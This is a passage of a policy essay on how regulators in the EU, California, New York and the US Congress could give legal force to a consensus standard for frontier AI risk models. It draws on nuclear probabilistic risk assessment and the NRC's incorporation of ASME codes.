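# How Regulators Could Give Legal Force to a Consensus Standard for AI Risk Models

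## What a risk-model standard is and what legal force can mean

A risk model is a structured account of how harm could come about, with estimates of how likely and how severe that harm is. Nuclear engineers have built risk models since the 1970s. Researchers are now trying to build them for AI, partly because lawmakers have begun to expect the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier developers) to assess whether their systems could cause serious harm. Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both call for such assessments but leave the method largely undefined.

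A consensus standard could supply the method. It is a technical document that a standards body agrees on under rules for openness, balance of interests and the handling of objections. It binds nobody until a legislature or regulator attaches legal consequences to it, which can range from a strict obligation to a mild influence on what counts as good practice.

### From a capability to a harm

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide risk modelling into two tasks. Scenario building traces the causal steps from a hazard (the source of the risk) to a harm. Risk estimation assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps. They argue that a developer needs both, since numbers alone give an incomplete account of the risk and decision-makers need estimates to weigh the scenarios.

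Take an AI system that is good at finding flaws in software. A criminal group uses it to get into a hospital's network, spreads through the network unnoticed, locks the patient records and demands money. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break scenarios of this kind into how often someone tries, how likely an attempt is to get through every step, and how much damage a success does. With invented figures, suppose that 40 groups each make five attempts a year without AI help. They get in half the time, spread unnoticed in 40% of those cases, and manage to lock the records in half of what remains. Each success costs $1 million. The expected yearly harm is then:

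200 attempts × (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5) × $1 million = $20 million

Now the AI system becomes available. Twenty more groups have the skill to join in, the chance of getting in rises to 0.6, and the chance of spreading unnoticed rises to 0.5:

300 attempts × (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5) × $1 million = $45 million

The AI system's own contribution is the difference of $25 million, which researchers call uplift.

A high score on a test of flaw-finding enters that calculation only indirectly, as evidence for the 0.6. This is why Jackson and colleagues treat capabilities as sources of risk and not as risks in themselves. A serious risk model would also give ranges instead of single figures, and these are hard to estimate because the errors can be linked. Anyone who has underrated the AI system at breaking in has probably underrated it at avoiding detection too, so the errors add up instead of cancelling out. Most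 current risk models treat the estimates as independent. Accounting for the links takes a lot of work, because five estimates make ten pairs that might be linked, and ten estimates make forty-five.

Nuclear engineers use a form of risk model called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which lists accident scenarios and estimates the frequency and consequence of each. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains PRA in a glossary entry, *Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA)*, with three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences might be. The agency adds a fourth on its *Level 3 PRA Project* page: how confident the analysts are in their answers. The fourth question may matter most for AI, because classical PRA assumes that engineers can list the ways a machine might fail before it does, and Jackson and colleagues doubt that this holds for general-purpose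 systems in open-ended settings.

### What the standard would contain

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget sets policy on how federal agencies use standards. Under its Circular A-119, *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, a consensus body must let interested parties take part, keep any single interest from dominating, give objectors a fair hearing and allow appeals on procedure. Consensus here means general agreement rather than unanimity, so a standard can be adopted even if a serious minority objects.

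Nuclear engineers have a consensus standard for risk models, ASME/ANS's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024), which the American mechanical engineering and nuclear societies publish together. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent for frontier AI. Most existing standards for managing AI risk address narrow systems, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found, and standards bodies largely wrote them before general-purpose models arrived. Going by the nuclear precedent and the gaps that Jackson and colleagues identify, a future standard would have to settle:

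- which harms, attackers and uses the risk model must cover, and when it may leave a scenario out;
- how to break a scenario into steps and deal with the links between them;
- what evidence can support an estimate (test results, records of past incidents, expert judgement) and how to combine it;
- how to express uncertainty, and how to check whether the answer flips when an assumption changes;
- how to record assumptions, and which events force a revision;
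- who reviews the risk model, and what happens to the faults they find.

Circular A-119 advises agencies that mainly empirical standards, such as those for methods of measurement, ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards that rest on less objective factors. A risk-model standard would belong in the second group because much of it calls for judgement, so a regulator should expect to read it closely before giving it any legal weight.

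### Duty, quality and acceptable risk

A law on AI risk has to settle whether a developer must have a risk model, how good that model must be, and how much risk is acceptable. A risk-model standard deals only with how good the model must be.

US nuclear regulation uses separate documents for the duty to produce a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the criteria for a good one, and the use of its results in decisions. A federal regulation requires companies that hold a combined licence, which covers both building and running a reactor, to develop a PRA for the first loading of fuel and to upgrade it every four years. The criteria for a good PRA come from the ASME/ANS standard and from an NRC regulatory guide, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020). Other guides cover particular decisions, such as whether to allow a change to a plant's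 licence, where the PRA result is considered alongside traditional engineering analysis.

A drafter who confuses these can leave a gap in the rule. If a regulation required only that developers follow the standard, a developer could model its risks carefully, find that they are extremely high, and still release the system. A numerical limit without quality criteria would let a developer get under the limit by leaving scenarios out, since each omission lowers the total risk estimate.

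AI has no agreed level of acceptable risk. Touzet and colleagues deliberately leave that decision to policymakers, and developers have not settled it either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published safety policies against criteria adapted from other high-risk industries, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many of the policies use words like "severe" without a measurable condition. California's SB 53 is more specific about severity. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, the law defines catastrophic risk in terms of events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. It does not specify what yearly probability of such an event would be too high.

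The separation between quality and acceptable risk is not quite complete. Suppose a standards committee requires developers to report a cautious upper estimate instead of a middle one. That is a rule about quality, but it also makes a fixed legal limit harder for a system to meet. An official who sets the limit therefore needs to know which kind of estimate the standard requires.

### One requirement at two levels

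Jackson and colleagues note that the same risk model may be sufficient for one purpose and inadequate for another. Choosing which safeguard to build first may require only a rough sense of which steps in an attack matter most, whereas enforcing a risk threshold may require conservative assumptions and an upper bound. Graded requirements build this into the standard by letting a developer meet the same requirement at several levels of rigour, with the decision at stake determining which level is needed.

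Suppose the standard requires developers at both levels to estimate how much an AI system raises a novice's chance of getting into a defended network. The levels differ only in the evidence behind the estimate. At the lower level, a developer could take published test results for similar AI systems, ask a few specialists to turn them into a range, and write down their reasoning. At the higher level, the developer would run a trial on its own system. It would recruit novices, give half of them access to the system, and compare how many in each group got into a test network. Specialists would then adjust the result for the differences between the test network and a real one.

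Nuclear analysts face a similar choice when they estimate how often a pump fails. *EPRI Guidelines for PRA Data Analysis* (Electric Power Research Institute, 2013) tells them to use a plant's own history as far as possible and well-founded industry data where that history is insufficient. The nuclear standard sets its detailed requirements at three levels, called capability categories.

### Legal effects, from strongest to weakest

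The effect of legal force is clearest when a developer departs from the standard. Suppose the standard requires a panel of human experts to supply the estimates, and a developer instead uses language models prompted to play the experts. Researchers have tried this method. Some participants at the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper had misgivings about it, but there was also a strong wish to see it properly assessed.

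If a regulation makes the standard binding, the developer breaches the regulation by departing from it. The regulator has to prove only that the developer did not convene the panel. Evidence that the language models gave better estimates is no defence unless the regulation allows exemptions or alternatives.

Under a presumption of compliance, which is how EU law treats certain product standards, the standard stays voluntary. A developer that convened the panel is presumed to meet the legal duty, on the points the standard covers, until somebody shows otherwise. The developer that used language models has broken no rule, but it must show from its own evidence that its risk model satisfies the duty.

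A regulator can also announce that it accepts the standard as one method of complying, as the NRC does for PRA. NRC staff state that their guides are not mandatory and that they will accept other methods that give a sufficient basis for the findings a licence requires. The developer with the language models therefore again has to make its own case, and its burden looks much the same as under a presumption. The developer that followed the standard has the regulator's published statement that the method is acceptable but, unlike under a presumption, no rule of law shifts the burden of proof in its favour. NRC staff may also review an application more deeply if it is novel or the circumstances are unusual.

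At the bottom of the scale, the standard is only evidence of good practice. A regulator or an injured party must prove that the developer fell short of its duty, and can use the standard to show what careful developers do. The developer can reply that its own method was just as good. Convening the panel would have helped its defence but would not have decided the case. Licensing is different even here, because an applicant must justify its request from the start. A nuclear licensee may use a document that the NRC has neither written into its regulations nor endorsed in a guide, provided it justifies doing so.

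This order ranks how much depends on the standard, not how demanding the law is. A binding standard set at the lowest level of rigour could require less of a developer than an accepted method with strict requirements.

### AI risk modelling in 2026

Such a standard still has little material to draw on. Jackson and colleagues (2026), who brought together 22 experts, report no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling or on best practice. This already matters in law because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues observe in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) that neither the code nor the AI Act specifies how to decide which methods qualify or how to settle competing claims. They propose three sensible tests, which somebody would still have to apply: whether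 developers can feasibly adopt a method, whether its benefit justifies the burden, and whether outsiders can check it.

Researchers have not agreed on basic questions, such as which model structure suits which risk or how many scenarios are enough. One leading approach follows an attack step by step, as in the hospital example. Another uses a Bayesian network, a map of linked variables whose probabilities change as evidence comes in, to judge whether a threat has crossed a threshold. Many current methods cover only part of the risk and may give only a lower bound on it, which makes them weak evidence that a system is safe.

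Validating AI risk models is even harder. Actuaries can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and the purpose of modeling them is to avoid waiting until they do. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks, such as testing how far the result moves when an input changes, or comparing one step of the risk model with a controlled trial. These checks can expose a bad risk model, but passing them does not show that a model is accurate.

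Workshop participants agreed more on how to maintain a risk model than on how to build one. They generally thought that developers should revise a model when the evidence changes, not only on fixed dates, and they wanted someone to track its assumptions over time. They also broadly expected the field to need several risk models, so that experts can learn from where the results diverge. A standards committee could turn these points into requirements now, but it does not yet have a comparable basis for prescribing a single estimation method.

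## Checking that the law lets the regulator demand and reject a risk model

A risk-model standard needs a legal duty to attach to. Before choosing a route, an official should therefore answer four questions about the statute:

1. Must the developer make a risk model?
2. Must the developer hand it over?
3. May the regulator name a standard for it?
4. May the regulator refuse or restrict the AI system if the risk model falls short?

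A legal duty to "assess risks" may not require a developer to make a risk model, because the developer could run a few capability tests and record the risk as "low". If the developer has to hand over only a summary, the regulator cannot see which scenarios the risk model leaves out.

The provisions on refusal need the closest reading. Some laws let a regulator stop an AI system once it has shown that the system is dangerous. Others let a regulator hold a system back if the developer has not shown that it is safe enough. The quality of the risk model matters far more under the second kind of law. Under the first, a poor risk model can even help the developer, because it leaves the regulator with less evidence of danger.

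### The EU AI Act

Of the laws that the EU, California and New York have enacted, the EU AI Act comes closest to a yes on all four questions. Article 55(1) applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls in this class. Providers must test their models, keep them secure, report serious incidents and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources".

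The article does not mention risk models. But Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so the Commission could argue that a provider that has measured only its model's capabilities has not assessed risk. The argument seems sound, though a provider could reply that a label such as "low" is already a rough statement of probability.

Under Article 91, the Commission can obtain a provider's assessment by requesting the documentation the provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, plus any further information it needs to check compliance. The Act does not require providers to submit their assessments unprompted, although those that signed the EU's code of practice have promised a report on each model. The Commission can also ask the European standards bodies for a harmonised standard and cite it under Article 40, but following that standard would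 be voluntary.

Providers can release a model without the Commission's approval, so the Commission uses its powers only when it has doubts. Under Article 92, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may evaluate a model itself when the provider's documents are not enough to determine whether the provider complies, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 then lets the Commission request compliance measures or mitigation, or have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

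Article 93 gives the Commission no express power to make a provider redo a poor risk model. The Commission can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation and authorised representatives, but not with Article 55, which contains the duty to assess risks. It can request mitigation only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It could restrict the AI model where that is "necessary and appropriate", but this would be a drastic response to one badly supported estimate.

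A fine is the more likely tool. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act's rules on these models, giving the Commission misleading information, blocking an evaluation or ignoring a measure requested under Article 93. It has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026.

### California and New York

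California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they approach topics such as setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assessing models against them, applying safeguards and using outside assessors.

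The developer chooses the thresholds and the method. A detailed risk model would satisfy the law, and so would a page of qualitative criteria that the developer followed.

When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. Normally every three months, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The statute gives that office no power to demand the risk model behind the summary. The state's Attorney General could probably obtain the risk model while investigating a suspected violation, and the law protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, but neither provides routine access.

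On standards, SB 53 requires only that a developer's framework describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice. Once a consensus standard for risk models existed, the developer would have to take it into account in that description. However, no California agency could require the developer to meet the standard or stop a release because the risk model fell short. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, for example when a developer fails to publish its framework, departs from it or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

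New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. The bill first passed in 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban could have given the state a basis for rejecting a weak safety case, but later amendments removed it and brought the law close to California's. Large developers will have to publish and follow a framework, and register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

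The New York State Senate's text of the amended article also has a section on rulemaking authority. The new office might try to use that authority to specify what a risk assessment must contain. A developer could object that the law's duties concern publication and reporting, and that a rule on the quality of risk models goes beyond them, but nobody has tested this objection.

Illinois has enacted a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, also sees signs of an emerging consensus on implementing and publishing safety frameworks.

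### What publication achieves

Publication is useful. Stelling and colleagues could score twelve companies' safety policies only because the companies had published them. Employees, journalists and prosecutors can also check a company's conduct against its published framework. A law like SB 53 lets the state enforce promises that were voluntary.

None of this is review, as the earlier hospital example can illustrate. Suppose that the developer overlooks the 20 criminal groups that the AI system brings in, so that its count stays at 40 groups and 200 attempts a year. Its estimate of yearly harm with the AI system falls from $45 million to:

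200 attempts × (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5) × $1 million = $30 million

The harm without AI was $20 million, so the developer now calculates an uplift of $10 million instead of $25 million. If its framework sets a threshold of $15 million, the developer can report in good faith that the system is below it. Readers of the summary do not see the list of attackers, so they cannot notice who is missing. The developer has followed its framework and published what the law requires, so the Attorney General would struggle to find a violation.

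A reviewer with the full risk model would ask why the number of groups stayed at 40. The reviewer could require the developer to answer and could reject the answer, which publication alone doesn't empower anyone to do.

Penalising a developer for departing from its own framework may also reward vagueness, because it gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep precise commitments out of the framework. It is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise to "consider relevant threat actors" than a promise to estimate how many new attackers its system will enable.

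Advocacy groups have made a broader version of this complaint. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations argued that transparency will keep falling short unless Congress pairs it with binding federal standards. They want the government to set those standards and want independent auditors to check the models.

### Three federal proposals, none of them law

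As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted none of the three serious frontier AI proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three, which are the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

**The FRONTIER Act** has two versions. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July, with Representative Lori Trahan among the sponsors. On 19 November, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of a revised version, with the full text to follow. The July version would have overridden state laws such as SB 53 and RAISE, but the revised one would leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call the Act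 the least prescriptive of the three proposals, with no binding federal safety standards.

The July text comes close to requiring a risk model. Large developers would publish a framework much like California's. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation". This verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, which the bill defines as ensuring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each. The verifier would probably need a risk model to make that judgement. However, the bill does not require the developer to produce one, and a right of access would be of little use without it.

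The access rights themselves are strong:

- a developer that redacts a published report must send the regulator an unredacted copy;
- verifiers must report at least every six months, to the regulator and the developer at the same time;
- the regulator can see the evidence behind a verifier's report on request;
- the regulator can order a fresh assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings.

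A risk-model standard could fit into the July text of the bill in several places. The regulator, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and for the verifiers' assessments, and either set of rules could cite the standard. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes frameworks as conforming to the minimum requirements, but section 4(a) of the bill, which requires developers to have a framework, does not mention those requirements. The penalty in section 4 covers violations of that section. A developer might therefore argue that it can ignore the minimum requirements without being fined, though adding one sentence to the bill would rule out that argument.

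The July text is weakest on the power to reject a risk model. A verifier can recommend corrections, and the developer must explain how it will respond, but the bill leaves the question of when a correction becomes mandatory to later regulations. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict an AI model only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, renewable on a new finding. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

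A bad risk model is not in itself a ground for such an order. But the Secretary must apply any published methods that bear on the finding. If the government had published the risk-model standard as one of those methods, officials would have to use it in their own technical assessment, which would constrain the government's analysis more than the developer's.

**The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would go further by requiring approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that in effect formalises the Trump administration's current approach. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent verification organisations. Licensing usually puts the burden of proof on the applicant, which suits a risk-model standard. The standard's effect would depend on the approval criteria. If a developer could get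 approval by passing a set of capability tests, the quality of its risk model would hardly matter.

**The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released on 2 December. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors' earlier outline also includes mandatory safety frameworks, civil penalties and emergency powers (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

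The government's safety standards might cover only how AI systems behave, for example by requiring them to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon. If the sponsors want officials to grade risk models too, the bill should explicitly give the regulator that power. The sponsors can still add it, since Beyer said when the outline came out that they were seeking comments on the text.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after enactment, although the emergency powers would apply almost immediately. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the largest developers could also have about 18 months before they had to hire a verifier. The regulator could take up to 180 days to write the licensing rules, and even if it licensed a verifier the day it finished, these developers would have another year to hire one.

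External auditors may have to judge risk models before regulators do. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors will also need a way to tell a good risk model from a bad one.

### The answers side by side

| Law or proposal | Must the developer make a risk model? | Must it hand it over? | May the regulator name a standard for it? | May the regulator refuse or restrict the system if the risk model falls short? |
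|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Arguably, as part of assessing systemic risks | Yes, on request | Yes, but following it is voluntary | No prior approval. The Commission can fine the provider and, where necessary and appropriate, restrict the model |
| SB 53, California (in force) | No. It must publish and follow its own framework | Summaries only | No | No. Fines for breaking the law or the developer's own framework |
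| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | No, much as in California | Mainly published documents and reports | Unclear. The rulemaking power is untested | No. Fines only |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (not law) | Not expressly | Mostly, for the largest developers | Probably, through rules for frameworks and verifiers | Only on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act (not law) | Depends on the approval criteria | Probably, with the application | Depends on the approval criteria | It can refuse approval. Whether a weak risk model is enough depends on the criteria |
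| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (not law) | Depends on the standards the government sets | Probably, since evaluators would work inside the company | Yes, if the power to set safety standards extends to risk models | It can block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous |

No row has a clear yes in every column. The EU has the best combination in force today, and a regulator there could start using a standard without new legislation. California would need to amend its statute first, and New York probably would too.

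### What a statute would still need

To get four clear yeses, a legislature would need to provide for at least the following:

- **A duty to make a risk model.** The developer must set out scenarios and estimate their likelihood and severity, for harms that the law names, before decisions that the law names. Those decisions should include using a system internally as well as releasing it.
- **A duty to submit all of it.** The regulator should receive the unredacted risk model with its evidence, and be able to put questions to the people who built it. FRONTIER's July text exempts verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests, which is one way to protect trade secrets without hiding them from the regulator.
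- **A power to name a standard.** The regulator should be able to adopt a standard in whole or in part, choose the level of rigour for each decision, accept other methods and drop a standard that has gone out of date.
- **A power to reject the risk model.** The regulator should be able to hold back or limit the AI system until the developer corrects the faults, subject to a deadline and an appeal.
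- **Penalties that reach all of these duties,** including any that the regulator creates by regulation.

The statute must also set the acceptable level of risk or assign that decision to someone. FRONTIER's test, which weighs benefits against risks, would set a permissive level. A system with expected benefits of $500 billion would pass despite expected catastrophic harm of $400 billion, even if the people harmed got few of the benefits.

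Developers will probably object most to the regulator's power to reject a risk model, and reasonably so, because experts do not yet agree on how to build these models. A hostile regulator could find fault with any of them, and a timid one could approve them all. A legislature could address this by phasing the power in. From the start, the regulator could send back a risk model that omits a required scenario, does not disclose its assumptions or gives no range of uncertainty. It could begin rejecting estimates on their merits later, once the standard defines a good estimate more fully.

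Even a well-drafted legal power is useful only if the regulator has the staff to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a proposed requirement for assessment before release would bind only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had the staff and tools to keep up. It also argues that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry of assessors.

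Staffing also affects how the deadline should work. If the law treats a missed deadline as approval, an understaffed regulator will approve risk models that nobody has read. If the law treats it as refusal, releases will be held up for no good reason. A drafter could avoid both problems by letting the regulator extend the deadline once, with written reasons, and charge developers fees to fund reviewers.

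## Making the standard binding by incorporating it in a regulation

Incorporation by reference makes an outside document part of a regulation. The agency cites the document instead of reprinting it, and the document then has the force of law. US agencies do this often. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Standards Incorporated by Reference (SIBR) Database* lists 8,719 different standards in federal regulations, on subjects from toddler beds to manufactured homes.

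For a risk-model standard, this would be the strictest of the main routes.

### Authority and the preference for consensus standards

Incorporating a standard gives an agency no new powers. An agency that has the power only to require developers to publish their safety frameworks cannot use a standard to regulate the quality of their risk models. Congress has not passed any of the frontier AI bills, so no federal agency has clear authority to incorporate a risk-model standard today.

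If an agency does have the authority, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs it to use consensus standards instead of writing its own, unless using them would be inconsistent with law or "impractical". *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, the circular that implements the Act, defines "impractical" broadly enough to cover a standard that is ineffective or doesn't meet the agency's regulatory needs. An agency can therefore reject a weak risk-model standard, but if it writes its own instead, it must report its reasons to the Office of Management and Budget through NIST.

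The circular also lists factors for an agency to weigh. Several of them would be awkward for AI:

- whether knowledge has moved on since the committee wrote the standard;
- whether the text has too much detail or too little;
- whether the agency can enforce it;
- whether it sets performance criteria (what the result must achieve) rather than design criteria (how to get there), where feasible.

A performance criterion for a risk model might require accurate estimates on questions with known answers, while a design criterion might require the developer to consult at least eight experts. Because nobody can check an estimate of an unprecedented catastrophe against past cases, a risk-model standard would probably contain more design criteria than the circular recommends.

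If no suitable consensus standard exists, the agency may write its own or ask a standards body to develop one. If it writes its own, it would normally have to print the whole text in the regulation, because the rules on incorporation presume that an agency's own publications are unsuitable for incorporation.

### From proposal to binding text

Those rules are in 1 CFR Part 51, which the Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2018) sets out. The Office publishes the government's daily journal of rules and notices. Its director must approve every incorporation. Together with the Office of the Federal Register's *IBR Handbook* (2018), Part 51 gives this sequence:

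1. The agency publishes a proposed rule. The preamble must summarise the standard and explain how interested parties can get hold of it. The Office returns the proposal if either is missing.
2. The public comments. The agency cannot rewrite the standard in response, but it can adopt only part of it, attach conditions or drop the idea.
3. The agency requests formal approval at least 20 working days before it intends to submit the final rule for publication. It sends a letter, the draft rule and a complete copy of the standard.
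4. The Director decides within 20 working days of receiving everything required. The Office offers no emergency review.
5. The agency publishes the final rule, and the standard binds from the rule's effective date.

The Director checks whether the standard is eligible, available and properly cited, but not whether it is good. The Office tells agencies that it cannot advise them on whether to incorporate a standard or which one to choose. If a risk-model standard omitted theft of an AI system by its developer's own staff, the Director's review would not catch the omission, so the agency and the commenters would have to.

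The wording matters too. Under *What is the proper language of incorporation?* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the rule must use the words "incorporated by reference". It must also identify the exact document, make clear that the document is a requirement, state where to find copies and cite the relevant statute. A rule for AI might read:

> Before releasing a covered model, a developer must prepare a risk model that meets the Level 2 requirements of XYZ 100, *Risk Models for Frontier AI*, First Edition, 1 March 2028, published by XYZ Standards. XYZ 100 is incorporated by reference. The Director of the Federal Register approved the incorporation under 5 U.S.C. 552(a) and 1 CFR part 51. Copies are available from XYZ Standards at [address], and for inspection at [agency address].

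Mentioning a standard in a final rule without this approval does not incorporate it. An agency also cannot incorporate a standard into guidance or an ordinary notice.

### Only the named edition binds

Part 51 limits each incorporation to the edition that the Director approved. If XYZ Standards published a second edition in 2030, the first would remain the law until the agency made a new rule and the Director approved the new edition. A developer that switched to the second edition could break the law wherever the two conflicted.

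This lets people look up the rules they must follow. In an early notice, the Office of the Federal Register complained that some regulations still cited old versions of documents while agencies enforced newer ones, so anyone who relied on the cited version would have followed the wrong rules.

The drawback of incorporation is that old editions can stay binding long after they are out of date. The NRC lists its main binding technical standards in 10 CFR 50.55a, published as *Codes and standards* in the eCFR. In July 2026, that regulation still required new reactor applications to meet a 1991 standard for safety systems. An AI risk-model standard of that age would predate the systems it was meant to cover.

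The same regulation incorporates the 1991 standard but expressly excludes the other standards cited in it. A risk-model standard would probably also cite separate documents on, say, questioning experts or running capability tests. The agency should decide which of those to make binding, get approval for each and name them in the rule.

### Adopting a standard with conditions

An agency can incorporate a standard without accepting all of it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has for decades attached conditions to the codes of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), including the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code, which covers the design, construction and inspection of nuclear plant components. The NRC's *Approval of the 2023 Edition of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers* (February 2026) proposed to incorporate the 2023 edition of that code.

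NRC staff sit on the ASME committees and debate the text during drafting. They then discuss the new provisions with other specialists at the agency, and NRC management approves a position on each one. Consensus does not require unanimity, so staff are sometimes overruled in committee, but the agency can still impose its position afterwards by adding a condition to the regulation.

The 2023 edition lets plant owners discard X-ray film of welds once it has deteriorated too far to be useful. The NRC's proposed condition would make them copy the film before that happens, for example by digitising it, and keep the copy for as long as they had to keep the original. An AI regulator might want a similar condition for the raw results of capability tests, because a reviewer cannot check an estimate if the developer has deleted the evidence.

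The NRC also wants conditions that would restore several bans on mechanical pipe clamps. ASME removed the bans partly because the NRC had approved clamps in individual cases. The NRC reasons that approving a clamp at one location does not justify unlimited use across a system, because many clamps together could weaken the system. A similar problem could easily arise with risk models. A regulator might let one developer omit a scenario for a good reason specific to that developer, and the committee might then let every developer omit it in the next edition.

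A regulator can also relax its conditions over time. In 2002 the NRC refused to accept ASME's move from three to five years between recertifications for some inspectors. ASME argued for the longer interval in 2024, citing better training and experience in other industries and countries. The NRC now agrees and proposes to drop its condition. It would also stop applying a condition on underwater welding to the new edition, because ASME has added provisions to the code that satisfy that condition.

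All this requires staff who understand the standard well enough to disagree with it. It also takes time. As of July 2026, the latest edition listed in the regulation was the 2021 edition.

### Code cases

ASME also publishes code cases, which are alternatives to particular provisions of its codes, usually at a user's request. NRC staff review each case and list the acceptable ones in regulatory guides, with conditions where needed. The agency then incorporates those guides into 10 CFR 50.55a. The guides are an exception to the presumption against an agency incorporating its own publications.

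A company can use a listed code case without asking the NRC first. When using a case for the first time, it must apply the most recent version incorporated in the regulation. The NRC also publishes a guide to the cases it has not approved, but it does not incorporate that guide in the regulation.

The NRC has created a faster track for uncontroversial cases by using a direct final rule, which takes effect on a set date unless significant objections arrive first. In September 2025, it published one approving a guide to cases that needed no conditions (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2025). The rule took effect in January 2026.

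AI risk modelling could use an equivalent, because methods change quickly and a binding standard would otherwise freeze them. In the earlier example, a developer wants to replace a panel of human experts with language models. If trials showed that the method worked for certain estimates, the standards committee could publish it as an alternative. The regulator could then approve it on the condition that human experts check a sample of the answers. After that single review, every developer could use the method.

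### Fixing the level for each decision

If a regulation incorporates a standard with two levels of rigour, the regulation has to specify which level applies to which decision. Otherwise, a developer could choose the easier level and claim to comply.

Pressure-vessel law already works this way. The ASME code sets requirements for Class 1, 2 and 3 components, and 10 CFR 50.55a specifies which components must meet each class. Components that form part of the boundary holding the reactor's coolant must generally meet the Class 1 requirements. Components in the NRC's Quality Groups B and C must meet the Class 2 and Class 3 requirements, respectively. The regulation refers to a separate guide for help in sorting components into groups.

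The regulation also exempts part of the coolant boundary from Class 1, the top class, if operators could still shut down and cool the reactor in an orderly way after that part failed, or if two valves can isolate it.

An AI regulation could borrow this structure. It might require the higher level before a public release and the lower level before a small internal trial. It could make an exception for a limited release that the developer can reverse within hours, and allow the lower level there too. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, could not use that exception because it cannot take them back.

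Such lines will be harder to draw for AI than for pipes. A pipe is either part of the coolant boundary or it isn't, but an "internal trial" can grow to include thousands of employees and then a few trusted customers. The rule would need to limit the number of users, the kind of access and the length of the trial, and developers will no doubt design their trials to stay just within those limits.

### When every shortfall is a violation

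Suppose the higher level contains 200 requirements and a developer's risk model meets 197. Under a binding standard, the developer has committed three violations, even if fixing them would not change the risk estimate. The regulator might not impose a fine, but the developer cannot count on that.

The NRC deals with this problem by authorising alternatives. A company must apply before it uses one, and must show one of two things:

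- the alternative gives an acceptable level of quality and safety; or
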